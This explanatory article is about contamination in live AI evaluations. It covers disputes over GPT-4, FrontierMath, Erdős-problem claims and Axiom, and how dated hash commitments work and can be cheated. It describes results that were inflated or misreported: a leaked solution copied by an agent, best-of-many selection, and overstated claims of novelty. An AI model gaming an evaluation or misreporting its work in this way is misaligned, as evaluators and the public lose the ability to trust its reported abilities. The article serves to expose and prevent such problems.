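# Timestamped commitments as a defense against contamination in live AI evaluations

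## What is contamination, and what would a dated record have to show?

A timestamped commitment is a public record, with a date outsiders can trust, of a text that its author cannot later change. The text is usually an answer to a problem, but it can also be a plan or a description of a system. Many announcements of new AI results raise doubt about whether the system worked out the solution or obtained an existing one, and people who test AI systems use these records to address that doubt.

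In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found references that already contained the solutions. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

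Weil deleted the post. The claim was at fault, but the work was useful, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later described it accurately as "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems". Contamination is any route by which an existing solution reaches the system, or the people running it, before they give the answer. Whether it matters depends on what the test is for. A model that finds an old paper has shown skill at literature search, but not at mathematical discovery. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition, under which contamination inflates a score when information correlated with the answer arrives by some route other than the capability claimed.

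The doubt matters most in a live evaluation, where organisers release problems for the occasion and give AI systems a set period to answer them. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a programming benchmark, collects contest problems as they are released, before correct submissions, hints or official solutions appear online. Such problems are fresh, meaning that their setters believe no solution is public when the test runs. The setters can be wrong, and their grounds for the belief vary widely. On Bloom's site, a problem counts as "open", roughly, if at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution and found none. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a challenge of ten research questions, set a stricter standard: an author had already solved each question, and the answer had never appeared online, in a talk or in any public forum.

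### How an existing solution gets in

The most familiar route is training data. If a model was trained on text that included a solution, it may reproduce the argument with no outward sign that the argument came from training. Developers state a training cutoff, the date after which no new data entered training, so only solutions that appeared before then could have entered this way. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems from Bloom's list. Aletheia produced a correct counterexample for problem 397, which later turned out to be a variant of a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team had scanned the agent's reasoning logs to make sure that it had not copied the solution directly from the literature. They accepted that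 the logs could not rule out something absorbed in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Search-time contamination happens during the test, through the web or through files the system can access. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades its severity by what the agent finds. Web addresses that reveal which benchmark a question belongs to are at the mild end. The article the question was written from is worse, and a page containing both the question and its answer is worst. A training cutoff gives no protection, since the model need not have learned anything in advance. As an example of contamination through files, Angulo and colleagues point to coding tests in which the project's version history was available in the test environment and contained the fix the model was supposed to write.

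They conclude that evaluators have to certify this route for each run, because a benchmark's makers cannot know what a given model will open on a given day. They also don't accept an instruction not to look as a safeguard, since the guarantee would then depend on the system under test obeying it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) draw new questions each month from recent mathematics papers and run the models without internet access.

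People can also pass a solution to the system. An operator who has seen a proof in a draft or a seminar can put it in a prompt, or merely steer the system by asking it to try one approach again. No log of network traffic would show where the suggestion came from. It is hard to say how small a hint would be enough. Even the belief that a problem is within reach may help. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, recall that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer. But a rumour that a solution exists is not contamination in the strict sense, which requires the solution or something close to it.

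### The order of the dates

Whether these routes were open depends largely on the order of events. The freeze time, F, is the moment after which nobody changed the system under test. The setters then release the problem. The commitment time, C, is the moment by which an answer provably existed in its final form. The official release of the answers normally comes last. The leak time, L, is the earliest moment at which the system or its operators could have obtained a solution or a close equivalent. L can fall at any time up to the official release, and it may differ between two companies that take the same test, for example if one of them employs a friend of the setters.

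Suppose an answer was committed at time C, and no leaked solution was available until a later time L. Everything that shaped the answer, whether training text, search results or a colleague's hint, had arrived by C. The answer therefore cannot have drawn on a leaked solution, whatever tools the system had and whoever helped it. This conclusion is unusually strong because it doesn't require trusting the company's account of its own methods. However, it covers only the committed text. Someone who repairs a gap in the proof after C may have seen the official solution, so the conclusion doesn't extend to the repair.

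If any part of the run came after L, the evaluator has to rule out each route of contamination separately. F must be earlier than L, or the developer could have trained on the solution. The system must have had no way to search for the solution, in files or online, and nobody who might have seen it can have been involved in the run. A result that fails one of these conditions may still be uncontaminated, since a model can overlook a page it could have read, but an outsider cannot tell. Only the condition on F concerns a date. The other two concern how the company ran the test, which a timestamp on the answer cannot establish.

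### What the timestamp leaves open

A company with a dated answer would naturally prefer to rely on C being earlier than L. To show this, it needs a latest possible date for the answer and an earliest possible date for L. The timestamp provides the first, but no public event provides the second. The official release, R, gives only the latest possible date for L. The public record may show that C < R, and L ≤ R by definition, but these two facts don't establish whether C came before L.

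L can even be earlier than the date the problem was posed, if the literature already held an equivalent result. Feng and colleagues mention Erdős problem 707, a conjecture that Marshall Hall disproved with an offhand example in a 1947 paper, decades before Erdős posed it. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have noticed. The same can happen with new problems. After a chatbot gave a good answer to Tamara Kolda's First Proof question, Kolda searched for a likely phrase and found the main idea in an older paper.

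Further searching can only move the known leak date earlier. The DeepMind team at one stage counted nine of its solutions as both autonomous and new. That count fell to five as the team and outside experts searched further, in each case because of earlier work in the literature and not a mathematical error. When a search finds no earlier solution, one may still exist. After an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a forum participant with a strong record of finding forgotten proofs looked for an earlier one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this search and concedes that it is "impossible to disprove the possibility" that one exists. It is no easier to show that a secret solution has stayed secret. Talwar (2026) observes in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that even a hidden test set may leak over time, through intrusions or simply through repeated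 use.

A valid timestamp can belong to a contaminated answer, as an invented case shows. On 10 January a mathematician posts the slides of a seminar talk on a university web page. The slides contain the proof of a lemma, in unusual notation. An AI company freezes its system on 1 February. On 1 March a live evaluation opens with the lemma as one of its problems, and by then the mathematician has forgotten about the slides. On 2 March the company's agent finds them with a web search and rewrites the proof. On 4 March the company publishes a hash of the answer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The setters release their solution on 15 March. C is eleven days before the official release, and the fingerprint matches the answer. But L is 10 January, when the slides went online, and the agent copied its proof from them.

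Different dates for the slides would have led to different conclusions:

| Slides go online (L) | Order of events | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | L, F, problem release, C | All three routes were open |
| 20 February | F, L, problem release, C | The slides cannot be in the training data; the result is clean only if the company blocked search and human help |
| 5 March | F, problem release, C, L | The answer cannot have drawn on the slides |

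The hash, its date and the official release are the same in every row.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents reached the proof on 5 September and a computer check was complete the next day. Two outside mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, made closely related results public on the night of 7 September. A hash of the proof dated 6 September would have shown that OpenAI had it before those results were public, but would not have answered Buckmaster's allegation that news of the pair's progress had reached the company before the proof existed.

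OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes the approaches as apparently different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's method differed from the pair's on a preliminary problem about the Euler equations but was similar on Navier–Stokes itself. By OpenAI's own account, the effort began after staff heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and the agents could read a cached copy of the internet. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. There was also no F, because OpenAI moved the agents to a further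 trained version of the model partway through. None of this is evidence of copying, but it means that the case for a clean result depends on L, which in turn depends on what reached OpenAI, when it did, and whether results about a neighbouring equation count as a close equivalent.

### Human help and selective reporting

Sceptics sometimes confuse contamination with undisclosed human help, which is a separate fault. If an expert who has never seen a solution suggests a good idea to the system, the expert has leaked nothing and C may be well before L, but the result is still partly the expert's. Lauren Williams, one of the First Proof mathematicians, told Scientific American that once people take part, it becomes hard to judge how much of the work is theirs and how much is the machine's.

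Selective reporting, in which a company shows only the best of many attempts, can also occur without any leak. If a system solves a given problem one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the company publishes only that success, a system that usually fails looks reliable. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a finding that companies on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, tested up to 27 private variants before making one public. Dating the answers does not prevent this, because a company could commit to twenty answers and later reveal only the correct one.

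Neither practice is a fault once the company discloses it. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during its First Proof attempts, staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful and had asked for clarifications after expert feedback. For some problems, they presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Such help and selection make the result harder to interpret, but readers know the conditions that produced it.

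Evaluators can address these doubts with tools that act on different parts of the timeline. A hash commitment establishes C without revealing the answer. Pre-registration, a dated public record of the plan made before anyone knows the results, makes it harder to leave out failed attempts. Freezing the system establishes F. If the organisers then run it in their own harness (the code that hands over problems and collects answers), they can also control search and human help. A wall-clock limit, which caps elapsed time regardless of how much computing the system uses, shortens the period in which a leak or a helper could affect the answers. An embargo, an agreement not to publish solutions or results before a stated time, can delay L as long as everyone keeps to it. Once the answers are public, evaluators can still compare a system's scores on old and new questions.

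## How did past disputes over contaminated results unfold?

Comparing scores on old and new questions settled one of the earliest public disputes over contamination, which concerned GPT-4 in 2023. Later disputes were harder to settle or foresee. In one, outsiders did not know what a company had seen or when. In others, the solution was in a paper that few people remembered.

### GPT-4 on programming problems, 2023

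When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published little about how the model worked but emphasised its results on professional exams, including a reported score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and posts the competitors' solutions after each one. The engineer Horace He then tried the model on some of the site's easiest problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the ten recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021, and Horace He suspected that the model had seen the older problems in training.

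Twenty problems is a small sample, but luck is a poor explanation. If the old and new problems had been equally hard for the model, the chance of all ten successes falling among the ten older problems would have been 1 in 184,756. It is more plausible that the newer problems were harder, but the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports evidence against this from a test that used only problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Contest setters are unlikely to have raised the difficulty that sharply within a week. Given only the title of a problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, with the round number off by one. The model had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

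OpenAI's own Codeforces score was not inflated, since the company had used recent problems and GPT-4 had done very poorly on them. The other exams came under suspicion, and nobody could sort their questions cleanly by date. OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. AI Snake Oil pointed out that this check would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. The bar exam may have been an exception, because OpenAI mentioned help from outside collaborators, which suggests that they had put together a new one.

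Within the year, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) published a larger study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. As a rough measure of how many copies of each problem might have been in the training data, they counted how often the problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that each one-unit rise in the logarithm of this count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5% for problems from before the cutoff, but did not change the odds for later problems.

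This is better evidence than a fall in scores. Harder problems would also lower scores, but they would not obviously explain why a problem's popularity on GitHub no longer predicted performance after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues still acknowledge that an unmeasured factor might affect both exposure and performance. They found the same pattern on Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, where neither GPT-4 nor its predecessor GPT-3.5 solved any of the seventy-odd puzzles released after the cutoff.

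The cutoff was less sharp than a single date suggests. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. For GPT-3.5, a weak association with GitHub copies persisted after September 2021, which the study suggests may be due to later rounds of training. An evaluator who relies on a stated cutoff is therefore trusting that the developer accounted for every stage of training.

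Still, the critics had nearly everything they needed. Codeforces dates its contests, so anyone could see roughly when the solutions became public, and OpenAI had stated a cutoff. For the newer problems, F came before L, and the model could not search the web. A date of first publication for each exam question would have let critics run the same comparison on the results OpenAI was advertising. A hash of GPT-4's answers would have added nothing, because nobody doubted when the model had produced them.

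### FrontierMath, 2024 to 2025

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was meant to avoid the contamination risk of public questions. The research institute Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write new problems, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and announced the benchmark in November 2024 with nearly all of it unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Many people assumed that no AI company had seen the questions.

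On the same day, a revised version of the benchmark's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, critics pointed out that OpenAI had funded the work and that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

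Disclosure was delayed partly because Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not mention the access to solutions. It also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the institute should have pushed harder for openness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

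An OpenAI researcher replied that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but the agreement was verbal. Critics answered that outsiders could not check such a promise, and that training was not their only concern. A company that holds the answers can test many versions of a model against them and keep whichever changes raise the score, so the answers can shape a model that was never trained on them.

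The held-out set was meant to settle the matter, but it raised new doubts. An Epoch AI official had at first given the impression that the set already existed, while the institute's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still building it. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would own and see the statements of the held-out problems too, and he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection has some force, because a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

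In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of around 10%. Contamination could explain the gap between this and OpenAI's higher December score, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several innocent explanations from Epoch AI. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 from an earlier version of the benchmark, where Epoch AI used 290 from a later one). OpenAI's December figures had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Because the two tests may have differed in so many ways, the gap is weak evidence for or against contamination.

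Comparing the held-out problems with the rest is more informative, because the same model attempts both sets under the same conditions. Epoch AI has done this for later OpenAI models. By 2026, FrontierMath was divided into a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder set, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for both, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers two earlier runs of GPT-5 Pro.

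| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has in Tiers 1–3, but worse on such problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant, but the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference on Tiers 1–3 is about 7.6 percentage points, so a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. The results are evidence against a large benefit from access, at least for these models. The held-out set in Tier 4 also meets Romer's objection, because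 Epoch AI withholds its problems as well as their solutions.

None of this settles what happened with o3 in December 2024. The scores also predate Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

A hash of o3's answers would have made no difference, because critics were asking what OpenAI had received before the model produced them. The dates on which Epoch AI delivered each batch of solutions would have helped, as would F for the version of o3 that took the test. Each delivery date is L for OpenAI, even though the solutions were still secret from everyone else. If F had come before the first delivery, OpenAI could not have trained or tuned that version on the solutions. A public statement in November of who had access to what would have helped even more, since much of the anger was about finding out late.

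### The Erdős problems, October 2025 to May 2026

The withdrawn claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems began with a more careful statement. According to eWeek, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil then described the ten as "previously unsolved" problems that had "been open for decades". The Erdős problems website did list them as open, but they had already been solved.

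The Decoder reports that Thomas Bloom based his objection on this difference, and the site's record supported him. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these changes only recorded the rediscovery of a years-old proof.

Bloom could refute the claim quickly because GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers. Weil had presented the result as new mathematics, but some of the coverage then wrongly blamed the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

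A short record of the task, made before the run, might have prevented the dispute. If OpenAI had written down that it was asking GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to problems listed as open, Weil's colleagues could have seen at once that his post described something else. Dating GPT-5's output would not have helped, because the papers it cited were older than the model.

People can make the same mistake without exaggerating. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the two hobbyists who had been prompting GPT-5.2, believed that the model had solved problem 333, on sums of sets of integers. Barreto posted the proof early on Christmas morning and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first case of its kind. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the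 error, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully. If he had published a hash of the proof, it would have dated the answer to December 2025, some 48 years after Erdős's paper.

OpenAI returned to Erdős's problems on 20 May 2026 with a result that held up. The question, from 1946, is how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. It used tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to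 the problem before.

This time the proof was checked before it was announced. OpenAI published it with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed its correctness and importance and gave a simpler version of the argument. Bloom was one of the nine, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* notes. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

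A correct proof may still be an old one, but the problem's fame was much of the reason to think this proof was new. The problem was among the best known of Erdős's questions, and mathematicians generally believed the conjecture was true. A published counterexample would have startled specialists, several of whom had now studied the proof closely. A forgotten solution is therefore much less likely than for an obscure problem like 333. Someone could still have been keeping a recent counterexample private, but no one has come forward with one.

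*AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, says the model worked with ideas that mathematicians had already explored and written about. According to the column, the model's contribution was to suppose that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until one gave a counterexample. This is not contamination, since nearly every human proof also relies on published techniques.

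Mentat reports that the model received only the statement of the problem, without hints. Outsiders cannot confirm this by repeating the run, because OpenAI has not released or named the model. A dated log of the prompts would have made the claim easier to check. A hash would have helped little, because nobody disputed who had the result first.

### Axiom's square-free numbers, 2026

In early February 2026 the start-up Axiom Math received wide attention for solving several research-level problems with its system, AxiomProver. One result concerned square-free numbers, which are not divisible by the square of any prime. For example, 10 is square-free, but 12 is not, because it is divisible by 4. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) studies how common "dead ends" are when such numbers are built by adding digits on the right. A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free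 whichever of the ten digits is added next.

A rough estimate treats the ten extended numbers as independent. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so the share of dead ends would be 0.608 × 0.392¹⁰, or about 5.2 in 100,000. But the ten numbers are consecutive, which makes dead ends much rarer. At most three of the numbers can be multiples of 4 and at most two can be multiples of 9, so each of the others must be divisible by the square of a larger prime. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* proves that the true share is about 1.3 in a billion, about 40,000 times smaller than the estimate, and gives a formula for every number base. AxiomProver produced the proof automatically from a statement of the problem in ordinary language, and wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

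The objection appeared in the press within days. On 9 February, Howlett (2026) wrote in Scientific American that one of Axiom's recent proofs had turned out to be "a misrepresented literature search result", and linked to this paper. The article, *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, did not identify the earlier source or explain who had found it.

If the result was already in print, AxiomProver could have found it by searching, absorbed it in training or worked it out afresh. The paper's description of the system as working automatically from a problem statement does not establish which of these happened. The Lean code would be equally valid in each case, because a computer check establishes that a proof is correct, not that it is new.

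A dated log of the files and websites the system opened during the run could have answered the charge of searching. It could not have ruled out training data as the source, and it would not have made the result new. A thorough literature search before the announcement would have been more useful, since it might have turned up any earlier proof. Axiom has since sent its work to academic journals, whose referees may catch earlier proofs. By May 2026 some of its proofs had reached peer-reviewed journals, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Ken Ono, a mathematician at Axiom, told Axios that the company pairs a conventional paper with a proof that a computer can check.

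Howlett presented First Proof as a response to claims like Axiom's, and noted that even Google's gold-level result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad had not come from a controlled experiment. The withdrawn Erdős claims and, on Howlett's account, Axiom's proof were weak because the solutions were public before the AI systems began work. Unpublished questions with sealed answers address that weakness, but FrontierMath also had unpublished questions, and the doubt about it arose from a private contract. Nobody in these disputes challenged the date of the AI's answer, which is the one thing a hash could have proved. Critics could date the Codeforces solutions and the old papers from public records, but they could learn when OpenAI received the FrontierMath solutions only if one of the two organisations told them.

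## How does a hash commitment work, and what does its date prove?

A hash commitment lets a company prove that it had an answer by a certain date without revealing the answer. Suppose a company solves a problem on the second day of a two-week live evaluation. Publishing the answer at once would prove the date, but every other entrant could then read it, and L would fall on that day for them. If the company instead waited for the official release without making a commitment, it couldn't prove that it had finished early.

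### Making and opening a commitment

The fingerprint comes from a public procedure called a hash function, usually SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For example, the hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf on every computer, and the hash of "abd" looks nothing like it.

1. The entrant writes the answer in its final form and saves it as a file.
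2. It generates a salt, a long random string, and adds it to the file.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file.
4. It publishes the hash somewhere that provides a trustworthy date, and keeps the file private.
5. After the official release, it opens the commitment by publishing the file, including the salt. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published value.

The entrant has to keep the file unchanged, because even one extra line break changes the hash. If a mathematician typesets the same paper again, the new PDF will often contain a different creation date, and then it will not match the commitment even though every word is the same.

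A commitment is *hiding* if nobody can learn anything useful about the text from the published value, which protects the entrant. It is *binding* if the entrant cannot open the same value to two different texts, which protects everyone else.

Binding depends on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ trials. That figure applies to a dishonest committer, who writes both texts and can use any pair that collides. Replacing a text that someone else has already committed would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, because the new text would have to match one particular hash.

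To hide a file, a commitment relies on the hash function being one-way, meaning that nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Cryptographers assume slightly more than this, because a one-way function could still reveal part of its input. But even if the hash function has no flaw, a rival can find the answer by guessing when there are few possibilities. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the entrant publishes the answer's hash without a salt, the rival can hash each number until one matches. This takes at most 1,000 trials, which a laptop can run in a fraction of a second.

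With a 256-bit salt, the rival has to guess the number and the salt together, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible salts. A machine that tried 10²¹ salts per second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to try them all for one candidate answer. A long proof is hard to guess even without a salt, but a rival who had obtained a draft could check whether it was the committed version. A salt takes almost no effort to add, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

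The rules also need to specify where the answer ends and the salt begins. Suppose an entrant writes both in digits, runs them together and hashes a string that starts 4170926. The entrant could later claim that its answer was 417, or 41 with a salt that begins with 7, and the hash would match either way. Putting the answer and the salt on separate lines prevents this.

The file should also name the entrant and the problem. Otherwise a second company could copy the hash the day it is published, wait for the first company to reveal the file, and then present the same file as its own.

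### Who vouches for the date

The hash carries no date, so readers have to rely on whoever supplies one. The simplest method is to post the hash on a public site. Readers must trust the site's operator to show the true time of posting and to prevent silent edits. A post on a large social network is fairly good evidence, because the operator has little reason to help the entrant and other people may see or archive the post when it appears. A post on the entrant's own website is poor evidence. The date on an entry in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, is also poor evidence, because it comes from the author's computer and the author can set it to anything.

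A more formal option is for the entrant to send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the authority never sees the answer. Readers have to trust that the authority is honest, that its clock is accurate and that it keeps its key safe. A dishonest authority, or anyone who stole the key, could sign a timestamp with any past date, and it would look just like a genuine one.

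Haber and Stornetta, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), set out to remove this dependence by making false dates infeasible "even with the collusion of a time-stamping service". In their linking scheme, the service combines each new hash with the previous link in a chain and hashes the result to make the next link. To backdate a document, the service would have to change every later link, but its customers already hold certificates that depend on those links. If the service also periodically prints a link in a newspaper, it cannot rewrite the earlier records even with its customers' help. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its hashes have appeared in the *New York Times*. A reader who checks such a timestamp relies on the hash function and on old copies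 of the newspaper.

The pair also proposed using random witnesses. The document's hash determines which of the service's customers must date and sign it, so the entrant cannot just pick friends. However, the entrant can change the salt to draw a new set of witnesses. If one customer in ten would sign a false date and the scheme calls for five witnesses, getting five dishonest ones would take about 100,000 draws on average, which a computer can make in a moment. With twenty witnesses, it would take about 10²⁰ draws.

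A service with many customers can save space with a hash tree, which Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) describe in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. Suppose four entrants submit hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The service hashes *a* and *b* together, does the same with *c* and *d*, and then hashes the two results together to get the root, which is the only value it publishes. To prove the date of its file, the first entrant shows the file, the hash *b* and the combined hash of *c* and *d*, from which anyone can recompute the root. With a million documents, each entrant keeps only twenty extra hashes.

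Bayer and his co-authors suggested printing the root in newspapers, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Services now often place it in a public ledger such as Bitcoin's blockchain, which thousands of computers store. Readers then have to trust that nobody can rewrite the ledger. They also get a less precise date, because Bitcoin's rules let the stated time of an entry be wrong by an hour or two, which matters if a live evaluation has a fixed closing time. An entrant can easily use several of these methods at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

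Timestamps can weaken with age. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the agents made it easier to forge signatures and factor keys at 1024 bits in RSA, a common signature method, but not at 2048 bits or above. These findings matter for old signed timestamps. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so readers cannot yet tell which other signed timestamps are affected.

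The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. This is only mildly reassuring about hash commitments. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions, including SHA-256 in some versions, but its designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which a commitment needs to be binding.

The holder of an ageing timestamp can renew it with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one. Bayer and colleagues explain that the new stamp should cover the document and the old certificate together. This corrects the 1991 paper, which suggested stamping the certificate alone. If someone learned to produce collisions, the old certificate could fit two different documents.

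### "No later than" and "no earlier than"

All these methods prove that a file existed no later than a certain time. Nobody can compute the hash of a file that does not exist yet, so the file must be at least as old as the published hash, but it could be much older. Even a linked timestamp, which has a fixed place between its neighbours in the chain, shows only when the service stamped the file.

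To show that C came before L, a company needs to prove only that C was no later than a given date. Other claims require proof that something happened no earlier than a given date, such as the claim that a run began after the system was frozen, or that the answer did not come from a stock of outputs collected over several months. Bayer and colleagues state that a document must report events nobody could have predicted in order to show that it was created after those events happened.

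A convenient source of such events is a randomness beacon, a public service that issues a new random value at regular intervals. The one run by the US standards agency NIST issues 512 random bits every minute. If a file contains the value issued at 14:00 and the file's hash appeared on a public site at 16:00, someone completed the file within those two hours. Readers have to trust that the beacon's operator gave nobody the value in advance. An entrant can rely less on any one operator by including values from several independent beacons.

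A beacon value in a file dates the file, but the ideas in it may be older, because anyone can paste a new value above an old proof. The value dates the work itself only if it influences the work. A company could use the value as the seed for the random choices a model makes as it writes. An auditor with access to the same frozen model could then repeat the run with that seed and check that it produces the same text. The check works only if the software gives identical results each time, which is hard to achieve when a large model runs across many chips. The company would also have to say in advance which beacon value it would use. Otherwise it could try a new seed every minute and keep the best result.

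In a live evaluation, the problem can serve the same purpose as a beacon value. If nobody outside the organisers' team could have foreseen the problem, nobody outside it wrote the answer before the problem was released. This inference depends on the organisers having kept the problem secret, so it doesn't work for Erdős's problems, which have been public for decades.

### Twelve predictions with one hash

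*Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007) demonstrates how to cheat with a hash commitment. On 30 November 2007, the three cryptographers announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the next year's election. They published the prediction's hash, made with an older function called MD5, and said they would keep the prediction itself secret until after the vote to avoid influencing voters. In fact, they had prepared twelve PDF files with the same hash, each naming a different winner. They listed ten of the files, whose predicted winners included John McCain, Barack Obama, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, and kept the other two hidden as a challenge to readers. After the election, a cheat could have published the file with the right name and deleted the rest.

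Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors had found collisions in MD5 in 2004, but those collisions were between random-looking strings, and many practitioners thought they would be of little use to an attacker. Stevens and his colleagues could start from any two documents. They computed extra data for each one that brought MD5 to the same internal state in both. If the two files were identical after that point, their hashes were equal. The team stored the extra data in an image object that readers of the PDF would not see.

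They merged the first eight files in rounds. Four collisions joined the files into pairs, two more joined the pairs into groups of four, and a seventh joined the two groups. After Al Gore was announced as a co-winner of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, they added four more files, including one that named him, which took four more collisions. Each collision needed less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC, so the same equipment could have produced all eleven in about three weeks.

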